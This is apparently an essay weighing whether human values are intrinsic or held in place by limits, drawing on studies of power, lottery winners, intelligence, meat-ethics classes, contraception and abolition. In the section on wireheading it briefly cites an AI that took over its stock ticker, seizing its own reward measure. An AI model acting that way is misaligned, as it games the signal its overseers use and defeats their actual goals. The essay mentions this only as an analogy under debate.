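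If power mainly reveals what people already cared about, the intrinsic reading gains some support, because loosening this limit would leave the underlying values in place. The findings about alertness fit Dietrich and List's theory, in which people's attention changes but how they weigh things stays fixed. The results from Switzerland are less reassuring, because leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but their selfishness increased with power about as much as everyone else's. Honesty and moral identity aren't the same trait, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other.

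In the Swiss experiment, power increased selfish choices most among leaders with high testosterone. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes a later experiment in which researchers told all 206 participants that they had earned the best leadership score, but told only half that they would be the boss of a group task. They again suspected that testosterone predisposes people to misuse power, and they attributed the corruption to inflated narcissism. A person can think too highly of herself and still care about honesty, though she may excuse her own lapses more easily.

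The effect of power may also depend on what people have learned to associate with it. The magazine Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so. If that is right, loosening the same limit can affect people from different cultures in opposite ways. But the researchers produced the feeling by priming, or using a brief cue to bring an idea to mind, and independent teams have mostly failed to repeat social priming results. Giurge and colleagues also point out that participants asked to remember having power may guess the study's purpose and behave as they think they should.

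*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers in which researchers had temporarily made people feel powerful or powerless. Overall, feeling powerful had no significant effect on helping, giving or cooperating. It made participants more generous when other people could see what they did (Hedges' g = 0.75). When nobody could see, it apparently made them less generous (g = −0.37), though that estimate is just compatible with no effect.

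This pattern suggests that powerful people care about their reputations, which we wouldn't expect if power freed them from other people's opinions. However, only 23 of the 106 results specified whether anyone was watching. The table of individual studies also contains errors. For instance, it lists one effect as −0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.62 to 1.14, which doesn't include −0.88. Several other entries have the same problem, so the averages need checking before anyone relies on them.

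### Lottery winners

Money is harder to study than power because researchers can't afford to make people rich, and people who grow rich on their own may have had unusual values to begin with. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes Junhui Wu and colleagues' review of 471 studies in 60 societies. People of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative. The correlation was 0.065, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the differences between people, and it fell to 0.016 when people acted in private. These figures don't support the idea that comfort makes people callous, but they compare people who were already rich or poor, so they don't show whether becoming rich changes a person's values.

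Lotteries come closer to an experiment, because among people who play, chance decides who wins. Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006), in *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution*, surveyed 342 American winners. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes and, less clearly, to government redistribution. Winners of larger and smaller prizes differed little in their broader views about inequality.

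Oswald and Powdthavee (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, used a British survey that questions the same households every year, so they knew what lottery winners thought before they won. They found that winners tended to move towards right-wing parties, and that those with bigger prizes moved further. Winners also became more inclined to agree that ordinary people already get a fair share of the nation's wealth.

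Much of this could happen without any change in values. A winner who had always cared a little about equality and more about her own family now has an estate to leave them, so an inheritance tax would cost her more than before. Winners also changed their views about ordinary people's share of the nation's wealth. Those views are partly beliefs about facts, but winning the lottery doesn't teach anyone how wealth is divided. The most likely explanation is that winners found it comfortable to believe the division was fair. In that case, self-interest changed the belief, and winners may never have noticed that they now cared less about equality. The prizes in the British survey were mostly modest, so it can't show how winning a fortune would affect people.

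### Cleverness and schooling

Intelligence is one of the two limits Armstrong named, and people differ in it enough to allow a comparison. *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) compared the intelligence of 7,070 people at age 10 with their social attitudes at 30, using a study that has followed people born in Britain in 1970. The more intelligent children tended to become adults who were less racist, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. Educational qualifications explained part of the association, but occupational class explained none.

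The study is large, and the twenty-year gap between its measurements means that adult attitudes can't have influenced the test scores. But it compares different people and doesn't show what would happen to one person who became cleverer. Clever children may have had more liberal parents, and clever adults may know better which answers sound respectable. The participants also all grew up in the same country in the same decades, and clever people may mainly learn the prevailing ideals of their time more quickly. A similar study in a society that prized obedience might find that clever children became unusually obedient adults.

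Even if intelligence does cause these attitudes, the result fits both readings. Cleverer people might have different values, as the limits reading holds, or they might share everybody else's dislike of unfairness and be better at noticing that a prejudice is unfair, as the intrinsic reading holds. Everyone in the study was also well within the range of ordinary human intelligence, while the forecast concerns minds far outside it.

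Schooling affects which questions people are willing to consider. The psychologist Alexander Luria found evidence of this in the early 1930s, when he interviewed villagers in Uzbekistan and Kirghizia while the Soviet government was introducing collective farms and reading classes. He later described the interviews in *Cognitive Development* (1976). In one problem, he told people that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. He then asked what colour the bears there are. Villagers without schooling often declined to answer. One said he had only ever seen black bears, and another said he would believe an old man who had seen a white one. People with even a little schooling usually answered "white" at once.

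Luria also asked people to describe their own characters and faults. Unschooled villagers tended to talk about what they owned or lacked, or suggested he ask their neighbours. People who don't examine their own character will rarely decide that part of it needs to change, so this habit could help keep their values constant.

Later work suggests that the villagers could reason in this way. In *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises*, Dias, Roazzi and Harris (2005) gave similar problems to Brazilian adults with little or no schooling, who reasoned much better when the problems were set on another planet. In Luria's interviews, a stranger from Moscow asked peasants odd questions while the state was taking over their land, and many may have thought it wiser not to vouch for what they hadn't seen.

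James Flynn, who documented the rise in IQ scores during the twentieth century, connected Luria's interviews with moral change. Flynn recalled asking his father, who was born in 1885, how he would feel if he woke up black. His father answered that this was a stupid question, because nobody had ever woken up black. It is hard to argue someone out of racial prejudice if they won't imagine being its target. Schooling that gets people to take such questions seriously could therefore change their moral judgments without changing their basic concern for fairness, or it could give them a new concern for strangers. Luria's interviews don't show which of these happens, because he was studying how people reasoned and not what they cared about.

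### An hour on the ethics of meat

An argument can make people compare things they usually keep apart, such as a pet dog and a pork chop. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested whether such arguments also change what people do. They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and had a 50-minute discussion. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

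The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases of at least $4.99, a rough cutoff for proper meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the group that studied charity. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, a later study by the same researchers, found a similar fall, from 51% to 42%, although it had receipts from only 113 of the students who took the class.

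Such changes can last. Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante (2023) found that students who heard a single talk about meat's effects on health and the climate were still buying less meat three years later. But the talk wasn't about animal suffering, so it may have worked by giving students new reasons to eat less meat based on things they already wanted, such as good health.

The meat studies are among the best available evidence about limits. They measured real behaviour and found the effect twice. However, only the first study assigned the argument to students at random. In the later one, everyone in the classes studied it, and the researchers compared their purchases with those of students who hadn't attended, who may have differed from them in other ways. Most students also didn't change what they bought, and those who did may only have applied an old dislike of cruelty to a case they had never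 thought about. If so, the argument changed their behaviour by making them *more* faithful to a value they already had.

Professional philosophers have had far more exposure to arguments than most people. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other subjects. But the ethicists weren't detectably less likely than their colleagues to have eaten such meat at their last evening meal. Years of thinking about ethics seem to go with different opinions but much the same habits and appetites. A person who could edit her appetites and opinions might change either one to match the other, which these professors couldn't easily do.

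### Foragers, farmers and fossil fuels

Experiments on students last a few weeks or years and change one thing about a person's life. In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the Stanford historian and archaeologist Ian Morris looked instead at whole societies over some twenty thousand years. He argued that the way a society gets its energy largely determines which values flourish in it.

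Morris describes three broad types of society. Foragers, who live by hunting and gathering, tend to dislike inequality of wealth and rank, and they tolerate a fair amount of violence. Farmers tend to think it right for kings to rule subjects, the rich to rank above the poor, and men to command women, and they are less tolerant of private violence. People in fossil-fuel societies believe in political equality and increasingly in equality between the sexes. They accept some inequality of wealth, though less than farmers do, and they tolerate very little violence.

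The proposed mechanism is competition between societies. Large-scale farming needs people to plough, dig canals and defend granaries, and Morris thinks strictly hierarchical societies organised this work better. They grew, and conquered or absorbed their more equal neighbours. Factories and markets later worked better where people could move freely and women could take jobs, so hierarchical societies lost their advantage. Values can spread this way without anyone changing their mind, because the societies that hold them prosper.

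Morris thinks evolution has given nearly all people the same core concerns, including fairness, love, avoiding harm and holding some things sacred, but that the energy supply affects how they interpret them. He opens with a scene from a Greek village in 1982, where he saw an old man riding a donkey while the man's wife walked beside him with a heavy sack. When someone asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey. Morris thinks the man had a sense of what was right, but that living in a farming society had made it different from Morris's.

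This theory combines the two readings. It says that core values stay constant because of something in people themselves, while the rest depend on how much energy a society can capture, which is a limit. It also has the problem of abstraction, since "fairness" covers both the old man's view of donkeys and his critic's. Only the theory's claims about hierarchy and violence could turn out false.

That part has some support, because farming societies in China, Egypt and Mexico, which had little or no contact with one another, all developed kings, nobles and official justifications for them. But energy use rose alongside writing, cities, armies and states, so its effects are hard to separate from theirs. The comparison also covers only three types of society, each with many exceptions, such as democratic Athens among farming societies and the Soviet Union among those that ran on fossil fuels.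 And societies in the same conditions should converge whether human values are stable or only look stable because of human limits, so we can't infer from the similarity between ancient kingdoms what their subjects would have valued if they had been free to choose.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard makes a related point in a reply in the same book. She distinguishes the values people actually hold, which she calls positive values, from real moral values, which they ought to hold. Morris explains positive values. But people who hold a value don't regard it as merely useful to their society. A peasant who obeys his lord because he thinks obedience is right would struggle to keep believing that once he accepted that the belief was widespread only because it suited farming. So if Morris's explanation is true, it best describes the values of people who don't know about it.

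Morris could answer that most people never ask where their values come from, and that many who do ask keep the same values. A father may accept that evolution made him love his children and still love them just as much. Korsgaard's objection is stronger for hierarchy than for love. The peasant obeys because he believes his lord deserves it, and the explanation of where his values come from undermines that belief, whereas the father's love doesn't depend on what he thinks his children deserve.

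Korsgaard suggests another way to understand the history. Perhaps people's capacity to value things tends towards real moral values, but social forces and ideology easily distort it. Farmers' approval of inequality would then be a distortion, and the more equal outlook of foragers and modern people would be closer to what human beings come to value when nobody has an interest in persuading them otherwise. On this account, limits hold bad values in place, and loosening the limits lets better ones recover.

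This reverses Armstrong's forecast, but its defenders need a way to identify distortions that doesn't depend on our disapproving of them, since people readily assume that the values they share with their own society are undistorted. They also have to explain why foragers, who had no lords to deceive them, were more willing than modern people to accept violence.

The two accounts give different predictions for what would happen if energy became scarce again. Morris's theory implies that hierarchy would regain its advantage and that people would eventually come to approve of it. If Korsgaard's suggestion is right, people who had once seen through the case for hierarchy might keep rejecting it even while they had to live under it.

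## Sex without childbearing

Contraception is a better test than farming or fossil fuels, because it loosened a single limit within a few generations and people argued about it in print at the time. Armstrong thought it had split the value bundle of sex and children. A value bundle is a set of things that people value together because they have always occurred together.

### What the churches taught

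Theologians left the fullest record of what people thought beforehand. John Noonan, an American law professor, collected Catholic opinions in his book *Contraception* (1965), and the reviewer in Time's *Church & Birth Control* thought he had proved that the Church's condemnation was consistent. But the reasoning behind it changed a good deal, as Noonan explained in the Catholic magazine Commonweal. From about 1100 to 1680, most Catholic moral theologians held that a married couple could lawfully begin intercourse only if they meant to conceive. By the end of the fifteenth century, some theologians in Paris had attacked this view and suggested that couples might also have sex to avoid adultery, for their health or even for pleasure. Nobody proposed love as a purpose of intercourse until the nineteenth century. In the 1960s, the Second Vatican Council gave love a value of its own in intercourse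 and turned down a request from 190 members to restate the traditional ranking of marriage's purposes.

Catholic theologians began to see purposes for sex beyond conception centuries before anyone had a reliable contraceptive, so the arrival of one can't have caused that part of the change in values.

Anglican bishops changed their position much faster. At the Lambeth Conference of 1920, a meeting of bishops from Anglican churches around the world, they warned against "unnatural means" of avoiding conception. Ten years later they voted, by 193 to 67, to let couples use contraceptives if they felt a moral duty to limit their families and had a sound reason not to abstain. The permission was narrow. The Anglican Communion Office's *Resolutions Archive from 1930* (2005) records that the bishops still held that marriage exists primarily for having children, and that they called sex between unmarried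 people a grievous sin.

In the encyclical *Humanae Vitae* (1968), Pope Paul VI rejected every method of birth control except abstinence, either complete or limited to a woman's fertile days. The Anglican bishops at the Lambeth Conference (1968) replied that they couldn't agree with him. According to EWTN's *The Immorality of Contraception*, Noonan later read the encyclical as forbidding couples to separate the loving and procreative meanings of sex. Angelus News, a Catholic outlet, gives the same reason for the Church's opposition to in vitro fertilisation, which allows people to have children without sex.

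People who accept this teaching value the connection between sex and having children for its own sake, so we can't describe their values by giving each a separate weight. If someone asked them which of the two they had truly valued, they would reject the question.

### A model of shame and risk

*From Shame to Game in One Hundred Years* (Fernández-Villaverde, Greenwood and Guner, 2014) tries to explain why ordinary families changed their minds about premarital sex. In its mathematical model, the stigma fades because pregnancy becomes less likely. In 1900, 6% of American women had had premarital sex by age 19, compared with 75% a century later. Over the same period, the estimated chance of becoming pregnant during a year of premarital sex fell from 72% to 28%. Contraceptives improved, and the share of teenagers using any method doubled from 40% to 80%. The pill made little difference to teenagers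 because few of them took it.

In the model, a young woman has premarital sex if her enjoyment of it, *l*, is greater than the expected cost:

l > (chance of pregnancy) × (shame + lost prospects)

Lost prospects are the lower earnings and poorer choice of husband that a teenage girl would face after an unmarried birth. Shame is what her parents have taught her to feel about such a birth, and it is weaker if many of her friends are also having sex. Teenagers are sexually active for only a small part of most years, so the model puts the chance of pregnancy over all the teenage years at 45% in 1900 and 20% in 2000.

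Suppose shame and lost prospects together come to 10 units. The expected loss falls from 4.5 units in 1900 to 2 in 2000. A woman who would get 3 units of enjoyment from sex would abstain in 1900 but not in 2000, although her values are the same.

Her parents also change how they raise her. They put effort into teaching her shame because they care how well she will live as an adult. When pregnancy becomes less likely, the teaching does less good, so they eventually do less of it. Their concern for her stays the same, but she grows up with different feelings about sex.

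Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues ran the model with each of these changes separately. The table shows the share of young women who have premarital sex.

| | Contraception as in 1900 | Contraception as in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Parents teach shame as in 1900 | 26% | 53% |
| Parents teach shame as in 2000 | 43% | 64% |

The total rise is 38 percentage points. Better contraception adds 27 points if parents keep teaching as they did in 1900, and 21 if they already teach as they do in 2000. So in the model, more than half of the change in behaviour would have happened even if parents had kept teaching the same amount of shame.

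However, the economists chose many of the model's settings to match American data from around 2000, so its success there proves little. The model's figure for 1900 is a better test, and at 26% it is more than four times the true figure. When they added a church and state that urge parents to teach shame, the model's figure fell to 17%, still nearly three times the true one.

The model may be missing the belief that premarital sex is wrong whether or not it leads to a birth. In the model, young women feel shame only about giving birth unmarried, so a woman certain she wouldn't conceive would have no reason to abstain. The bishops of 1930, by contrast, resolved that fear of the consequences could never be a Christian's ultimate motive for chastity before marriage.

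### What Americans think now

The General Social Survey has tracked Americans' views on premarital sex since 1972. Downey's *Sexual morality* reports that the share calling it always or almost always wrong fell from about 47% in 1972 to about 20% in 2024. Disapproval was more than 70% among people born in 1900 and is close to 10% among those born in the 2000s.

Acceptance came after the change in behaviour. In 1968, about 40% of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15% of women of all ages thought it was acceptable in at least some cases. Part of the delay arose because the surveys included older women, who had grown up when the risks were greater.

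In May 2026, 83% of Americans considered birth control morally acceptable and 65% accepted sex between unmarried people, according to Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*. The figure for birth control is the lowest since Gallup began asking in 2012. It was 92% in 2022 (Good Faith Media, *Gallup Poll Finds Increasingly Restrictive Beliefs on Morality of Several Issues*, 2026). Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026) reports a higher figure for contraceptives, 91%, but that includes people who said that using them isn't a moral issue. Acceptance of sex between unmarried people rose from 53% in 2001 to 69% in 2018 (Gallup, 2018).

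These polls measure what people consider permissible, which is not enough to support Armstrong's story. Someone can think contraception harmless and still care more about her children than about sex. Even approval of premarital sex is often lukewarm. When about 40% of Americans called it "not wrong at all", NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, estimated that only a quarter of that group thought it was always right. Most of the others probably saw nothing wrong with it in itself but thought it advisable only in some circumstances.

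### Would people have agreed beforehand?

Prior endorsement is the most direct of the four tests for a historical change. Charles Gore, a former Bishop of Oxford, is a useful case because he understood what contraceptives did and where they might lead. In *Lambeth on Contraceptives*, Gore (1930) quoted a writer who saw that advocates of contraception wanted to treat parenthood and erotic love as separate pursuits. Gore thought this was accurate and condemned the movement, so more information about contraception would hardly have changed his mind.

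But Gore also complained that people had been "always seeking to separate the pleasure from its end", and the history of birth rates suggests he was right. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, long before the pill, as couples turned to withdrawal and other old methods. Gore described a trial at a Cambridge clinic in which 155 of 247 patients gave up the methods the clinic had suggested because they found them ineffective, distressing or troublesome. There were 78 unwanted pregnancies. These patients wanted sex without conception before anyone could reliably provide it, though people who go to a birth control clinic aren't typical.

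Wanting fewer children is also different from not wanting children. A couple who stop at two may value them as much as their great-grandparents valued eight. Surveys in rich countries have regularly found that people end up with fewer children than they would like, which suggests that their desire for children has not disappeared. However, people can name an ideal family size without considering housing and work, and may prefer a smaller family once they do. Armstrong wrote that the old bundle had turned into "enjoy sex", but that description leaves out most parents.

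There is much less evidence that people already approved of premarital sex. In Essex County, Massachusetts, 53% of all criminal cases between 1700 and 1785 concerned sex before marriage. People often broke the rule, but many evidently thought it worth enforcing. Some who broke it may have accepted a looser version. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Do Premarital Sex Partners Still Reduce Marital Quality?*, plenty of Americans had premarital sex before the 1960s, but most of those couples went on to marry. Such couples might have approved of contraception within marriage and still been shocked by today's attitudes to casual sex.

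Armstrong thought that a survey taken before contraception would have produced especially mixed answers if medicine had already made childbirth safe. Safety matters here because a woman who is afraid of dying in labour has a reason to want contraception however much she values children. To make the survey fair, researchers would first have to ask her to imagine a safe birth.

### Changed risks and changed verdicts

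If people condemned premarital sex mainly because it led to unmarried births, they could come to accept it as the risk of pregnancy fell, without changing their values. An English statute of 1610 fits this explanation. It sent unmarried mothers to a house of correction for a year if the parish might have to support the child, so the authorities seem to have worried about the expense.

Contraception also made adultery much less likely to lead to pregnancy, yet Downey found that disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in fifty years. The likely reason is that people object to it mostly as a betrayal, which contraception doesn't prevent. Downey conjectures that objections based on immediate harm last longer than those based on religion or social norms. His idea is compatible with the economists' model, since betrayal hurts people as much as ever, while an unplanned pregnancy has become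 less likely and less ruinous.

Better contraceptives don't explain why the Anglican bishops reversed themselves between 1920 and 1930. Gore quoted a book on the Cambridge trial, which concluded that birth control technique had made no substantial progress in fifty years. A journal editor who supported the bishops credited advances in psychology and a shift in medical opinion, but Gore disputed both. The bishops may well have changed some of their factual beliefs, but probably not their beliefs about how reliable contraceptives were.

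### Two churches and the same inventions

Western European countries ended most legal penalties for illegitimate children at about the same time. England and Germany began in 1969, and France, Italy and Spain followed by 1981. The shared timing is weak evidence for either reading, because similar countries faced similar conditions and could copy one another.

The division between the churches is more informative. In 1920, Anglican and Catholic leaders both condemned contraception, and they had the same scriptures and many of the same early authorities. By 1968 they had reached opposite conclusions about the same contraceptives. Perhaps their shared values had never settled what to do once sex and conception could be separated. They may also just have made decisions differently, since Anglican bishops could vote to overturn an earlier resolution, while a pope had to consider what his predecessors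 had taught.

### When sex became dangerous again

The last test is whether the old verdict returns when the old conditions do. The evidence is only partial, because no large society has lost contraception and then answered the same questions about premarital sex. The closest case is AIDS, which made sex with a new partner dangerous again. After adjusting for year of birth, Downey found that opposition to premarital sex rose between 1980 and 2000. The effect was small, about 8 percentage points between its highest and lowest levels. It also coincided with the rise of the religious right, so fear of disease may not have been the main cause. In any case, people with constant values would also judge casual sex more harshly if it became more likely to kill someone.

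The recent fall in Gallup's figures is harder to connect with any limit, since contraceptives haven't become less effective. In the economists' model, access to abortion works like better contraception, so the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to let American states ban abortion should have made premarital sex somewhat less acceptable. But it should also have made birth control more useful, and acceptance of birth control has fallen. Much of that fall came in a single year, so it may be a passing fluctuation.

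### Was a reward taken over?

Turner rejected Armstrong's comparison with the AI that took over its stock ticker, because he thought different kinds of experience had reinforced people's desires for sex and for children. A girl might come to love small children by looking after her baby brother, and years later start to want sex through different experiences. Contraception lets her act on one desire without the other. A closer human equivalent of wireheading would be an electrode that triggered this reinforcement directly, and she may not want one.

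Another problem with the comparison is that the people who set up the ticker cared about the company and used the share price only to measure its success, whereas people can want both sex and children for their own sake. The comparison works better if evolution is the owner, with children as its goal and pleasure as the ticker, but evolution has no goals, and hardly anyone has ever wanted as many descendants as possible.

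Turner's objection refutes the comparison with wireheading but not Armstrong's doubt about the past. A woman can acquire two desires separately without ever deciding how much of one she would give up for the other.

Turner's account even partly supports the limits reading across generations. If people learn what to care about from experience, those who grow up under different conditions may learn to care about different things. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues imagined a girl who moves, at about 15, from a country with poor contraception to one with good contraception. In the model she is less likely to have premarital sex than girls born there, because she still feels the shame her parents taught her. But if she later has a daughter in the new country, she will have less reason to teach her the same shame, so the value can disappear from the family even though the mother kept it after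 the limit was gone.

The American surveys partly fit this pattern, since Downey found that differences between birth years explain most of the change in attitudes to premarital sex. But some people also changed their minds as adults. Among people born in the 1940s, the share who see nothing wrong with premarital sex rose by 10 percentage points in two decades, according to the political scientist Ryan Burge, quoted in GetReligion's *Religious doctrines on sex beliefs are changing big time in American culture*.

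### The value missing from the bundle

Armstrong's bundle contained only sex and children. Many people also valued chastity before marriage, and some saw it as more than a precaution against pregnancy. The bishops of 1930, for example, based it on love of God and reverence for his laws. Chastity lost most of its public support in America after pregnancy became easier to avoid. That is the best evidence for the limits reading in this case, though the economists' model fits poorly for 1900, which suggests that the risk of pregnancy wasn't the only thing sustaining chastity. Armstrong's omission of chastity is also telling, since people tend to stop counting a value once it has faded.

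The evidence on sex and children favours the view that people hold these values for their own sake, not just because of human limits. Couples tried to have sex without having children long before they had good contraception, and most people still want children now that they can easily avoid having them. Americans also condemn adultery about as widely as they did in 1972, although contraception has made it much easier to hide.

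## Slavery and same-sex relationships

Contraception changed what people could do with their own lives. The end of slavery and the acceptance of gay couples also raise the question of whom a value applies to. A planter in 1750 could care about freedom and family as much as anyone does now and still sell a child away from her mother. Later generations who condemned him may have applied an old value to people he had left out, or they may have come to care about something he never did.

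### Withheld or absent

The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams defends the first account. In a 1999 essay on the idea of moral progress, she argued that people's moral beliefs improve when they better understand the moral concepts they already have. On this view, Europeans already had the idea of justice they needed to condemn slavery, but wrongly failed to apply it to Africans. She has also argued that slaveholding societies showed "affected ignorance", choosing not to know what they could and should have known. In *Making Space for Justice*, she treats progressive social movements, including abolitionism, as a source of moral inquiry as well as political action.

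A rival account holds that the people a value covers are part of the value itself. A woman who loves her own children doesn't necessarily love all children, and if she came to love them all, she would care about something new. Likewise, a planter who cared about the freedom of Englishmen may never have cared about freedom in general.

Both accounts can fit the same history, just as "fairness" could describe two villages with opposite rules about land. They differ on why the planter left Africans out. He might have extended his value to them if he had excluded them for a reason he later gave up, such as a belief that nature had made them fit for servitude. But if he simply cared about his own kind, better information would not have led him to include them.

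Defenders of slavery cited the Bible, claimed that Africans were inferior and described plantations as kinder than English factories. People don't normally defend owning ordinary property, such as a plough, so these defenders evidently felt that owning a person needed a justification. That supports Moody-Adams. But many of these defences were replies to critics, so they may only show what slaveholders had to say once someone had challenged them.

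Her account also has a problem with hindsight. Eighteenth-century Europeans had inherited a concept of justice, but also concepts of natural rank and property, which fitted slavery quite well. Abolitionists extended the concept of justice at the expense of the others. If we call justice fundamental mainly because we approve of it, we are choosing the true values after the fact.

### Objections before the movement

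Some people objected to slavery long before anyone organised against it. Aristotle reported that some of his contemporaries thought it unjust because it rested on force. Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop, preached against owning human beings at all. In 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, asked other Quakers how they would like it if someone carried them off and sold them. They pointed out that the rule to treat others as you wish to be treated makes no exception for colour. The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed it on, and the yearly meeting declined to rule on it. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid members to own slaves until 1776.

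Some slaveholders agreed with the critics. Patrick Henry, the Virginian remembered for demanding liberty or death, admitted in a 1773 letter that he couldn't justify owning slaves and kept them because living without them would be inconvenient. His is an unusually clear case of a withheld value.

Enslaved people objected by running away, by revolting and, where they could, by writing. In 1777 Prince Hall and other black petitioners told the Massachusetts legislature that they had the same natural right to freedom as all other people. Ottobah Cugoano, whom slave traders had kidnapped in West Africa as a boy, published a book in London in 1787 that called for the complete abolition of slavery.

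These objections matter for prior endorsement because the result depends on whom we ask. In late eighteenth-century Jamaica, about nine in ten people were enslaved. A survey of the island's free inhabitants would have found wide support for slavery, even though most Jamaicans presumably wanted to be free. Historians who write that "people at the time" accepted slavery are often counting only the free.

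However, someone can want freedom for himself without condemning slavery. The Maroons of Jamaica, communities of people who had escaped from slavery and their descendants, fought the British for years, but in a treaty of 1739 they agreed to hand back future runaways. They may have agreed to this only to get peace, so the treaty doesn't prove that they approved of slavery for others. But it does make a revolt weaker evidence of the later verdict than a petition like Hall's or a book like Cugoano's. Some enslaved people and some free ones clearly endorsed the general principle in advance, but it is uncertain what most of the others would have said about it.

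### A slave captain who knew the facts

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opened a 2014 lecture on British abolition with the example of John Newton, who commanded slave ships in the 1750s and later wrote "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious and had no moral scruples about the slave trade. He looked back on it with horror only later in life, when abolitionists had begun to challenge it seriously.

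Newton still approved of the slave trade after he had seen the chains, the disease and the deaths on the ships, so ignorance of those conditions can't explain his approval. Most Britons had never seen a slave ship, and they probably learned something new from the abolitionists' diagram of people packed into the hold of the *Brookes*. Duncker and Asch would expect changed factual beliefs to explain the changed verdict, which seems to fit these Britons better than it fits Newton. By the time he condemned the trade in print, in 1788, other people had begun to treat it as a disgrace. Moody-Adams could say that he had always known enough and had avoided thinking about it. Someone who believes he acquired a new value could say that he got it from the abolitionist movement.

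Arguments from shared principles don't seem to have been enough either. Anderson (2015) concluded from the history of American abolitionism that traditional moral arguments, including the Golden Rule, largely failed against biases that racism and inequality had entrenched. Pro-slavery ministers said the Golden Rule required a master to treat his slave as he would reasonably want a master to treat him if he were a slave. They could therefore accept the rule without accepting the conclusion the Germantown Quakers drew from it.

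This counts against the simplest version of Moody-Adams's account, in which people only need to notice what their values imply. It fits better with affected ignorance, since people who benefit from a mistake have a motive to keep making it. Anderson traces such mistakes to social power and hierarchy, and thinks people are more likely to correct them when everyone affected can take part in the argument. If she is right, Hume was partly right to connect justice with rough equality of power. Masters could keep an unfair principle as long as nobody could hold them accountable for it, which gives the limits reading some support.

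*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes what followed emancipation as a set of experiments in living. Haiti, Jamaica and the United States had to find out how people would work without slavery, and freed people's disputes over the terms of work helped shape what freedom meant. In Jamaica, for example, many freed people left the plantations to farm their own plots, although planters wanted them to keep cutting cane for wages. An English abolitionist in 1800 might have had no view on whether freedom included a right to refuse plantation work. To that extent, people settled part of this value after emancipation, as Armstrong thinks they did with contraception.

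Most people now describe abolition as moral learning. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) asks how we can know this without assuming our current beliefs are right, and looks for an answer in the lessons people drew from emancipation. Her approach is useful here because she examines how people changed their minds. Whether the change corrected a bias is partly a historical question, and we can investigate it without first deciding which verdict we prefer.

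### Whether abolition had to happen

Many Britons expressed distaste for slavery before the 1780s without acting on it. In *Moral Capital* (2006), the historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues that the American Revolution changed this. The British mocked colonists for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that Britain ran the slave trade. Each side then had a reason to appear less guilty than the other. After Britain lost the war, a campaign against the trade offered a way to restore the nation's reputation for virtue, and it gave the campaigners moral standing they could use for other causes. Brown thinks the movement could easily not have happened.

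William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) draws on Brown's work to argue that the abolition of slavery itself may have been contingent, meaning that it could plausibly not have happened. Slavery was still profitable when Britain turned against it. The Netherlands was also rich, commercial and largely Protestant, but it produced no comparable abolition movement. Industry does not make forced labour obsolete either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union both used it.

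Historians disagree about how much abolition depended on chance. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery as its sugar colonies declined, which would make abolition far less surprising. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still valuable and growing when Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807. Manisha Sinha argues in *The Slave's Cause* (2016) that resistance by enslaved people was central to abolition. If she is right, there was pressure against slavery wherever it existed, and abolition depended less on what a few Quakers and politicians happened to do. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, for example, a revolt that began in 1791 destroyed slavery and led to the independence of Haiti.

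Even if MacAskill is right that the end of slavery was contingent, people's values may not have been equally contingent. On Brown's account, many Britons already disliked slavery, and it was an accident of history that they organised against it. Without the American Revolution, they might have kept their slave colonies while holding the same values as the Britons who gave them up. But their descendants, growing up two centuries later in a country that still had slaves, might not have disliked slavery at all. A political accident could therefore have eventually changed people's values.

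Thomas Haskell suggested in a 1985 article that capitalism had widened people's concern by increasing their power to act at a distance. People rarely blame themselves for suffering they can't affect. Long-distance trade taught merchants to foresee and control the remote effects of their actions, so distant suffering that had once seemed beyond their control began to look like something they were allowing. On this account, people keep the rule that one should help when one can, but they can help in more cases. That is the opposite of Armstrong's forecast, because loosening a limit makes people more faithful to a value they already held. But the Dutch, who traded as widely as anybody, are a problem for Haskell's account too.

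### Americans and gay couples

Opinion about same-sex relationships changed much faster. In the General Social Survey, Americans' support for same-sex marriage rose from roughly one in eight in 1988, when the question was first included, to about two-thirds by 2018. The share who said sex between two adults of the same sex is always wrong rose slightly from the 1970s to about three-quarters around 1990, then fell below half by the early 2010s.

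Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that Americans' support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2022, then slipped to 65% by May 2026. The share who call gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022, dropped to 64% within a year, and was 62% in May 2026.

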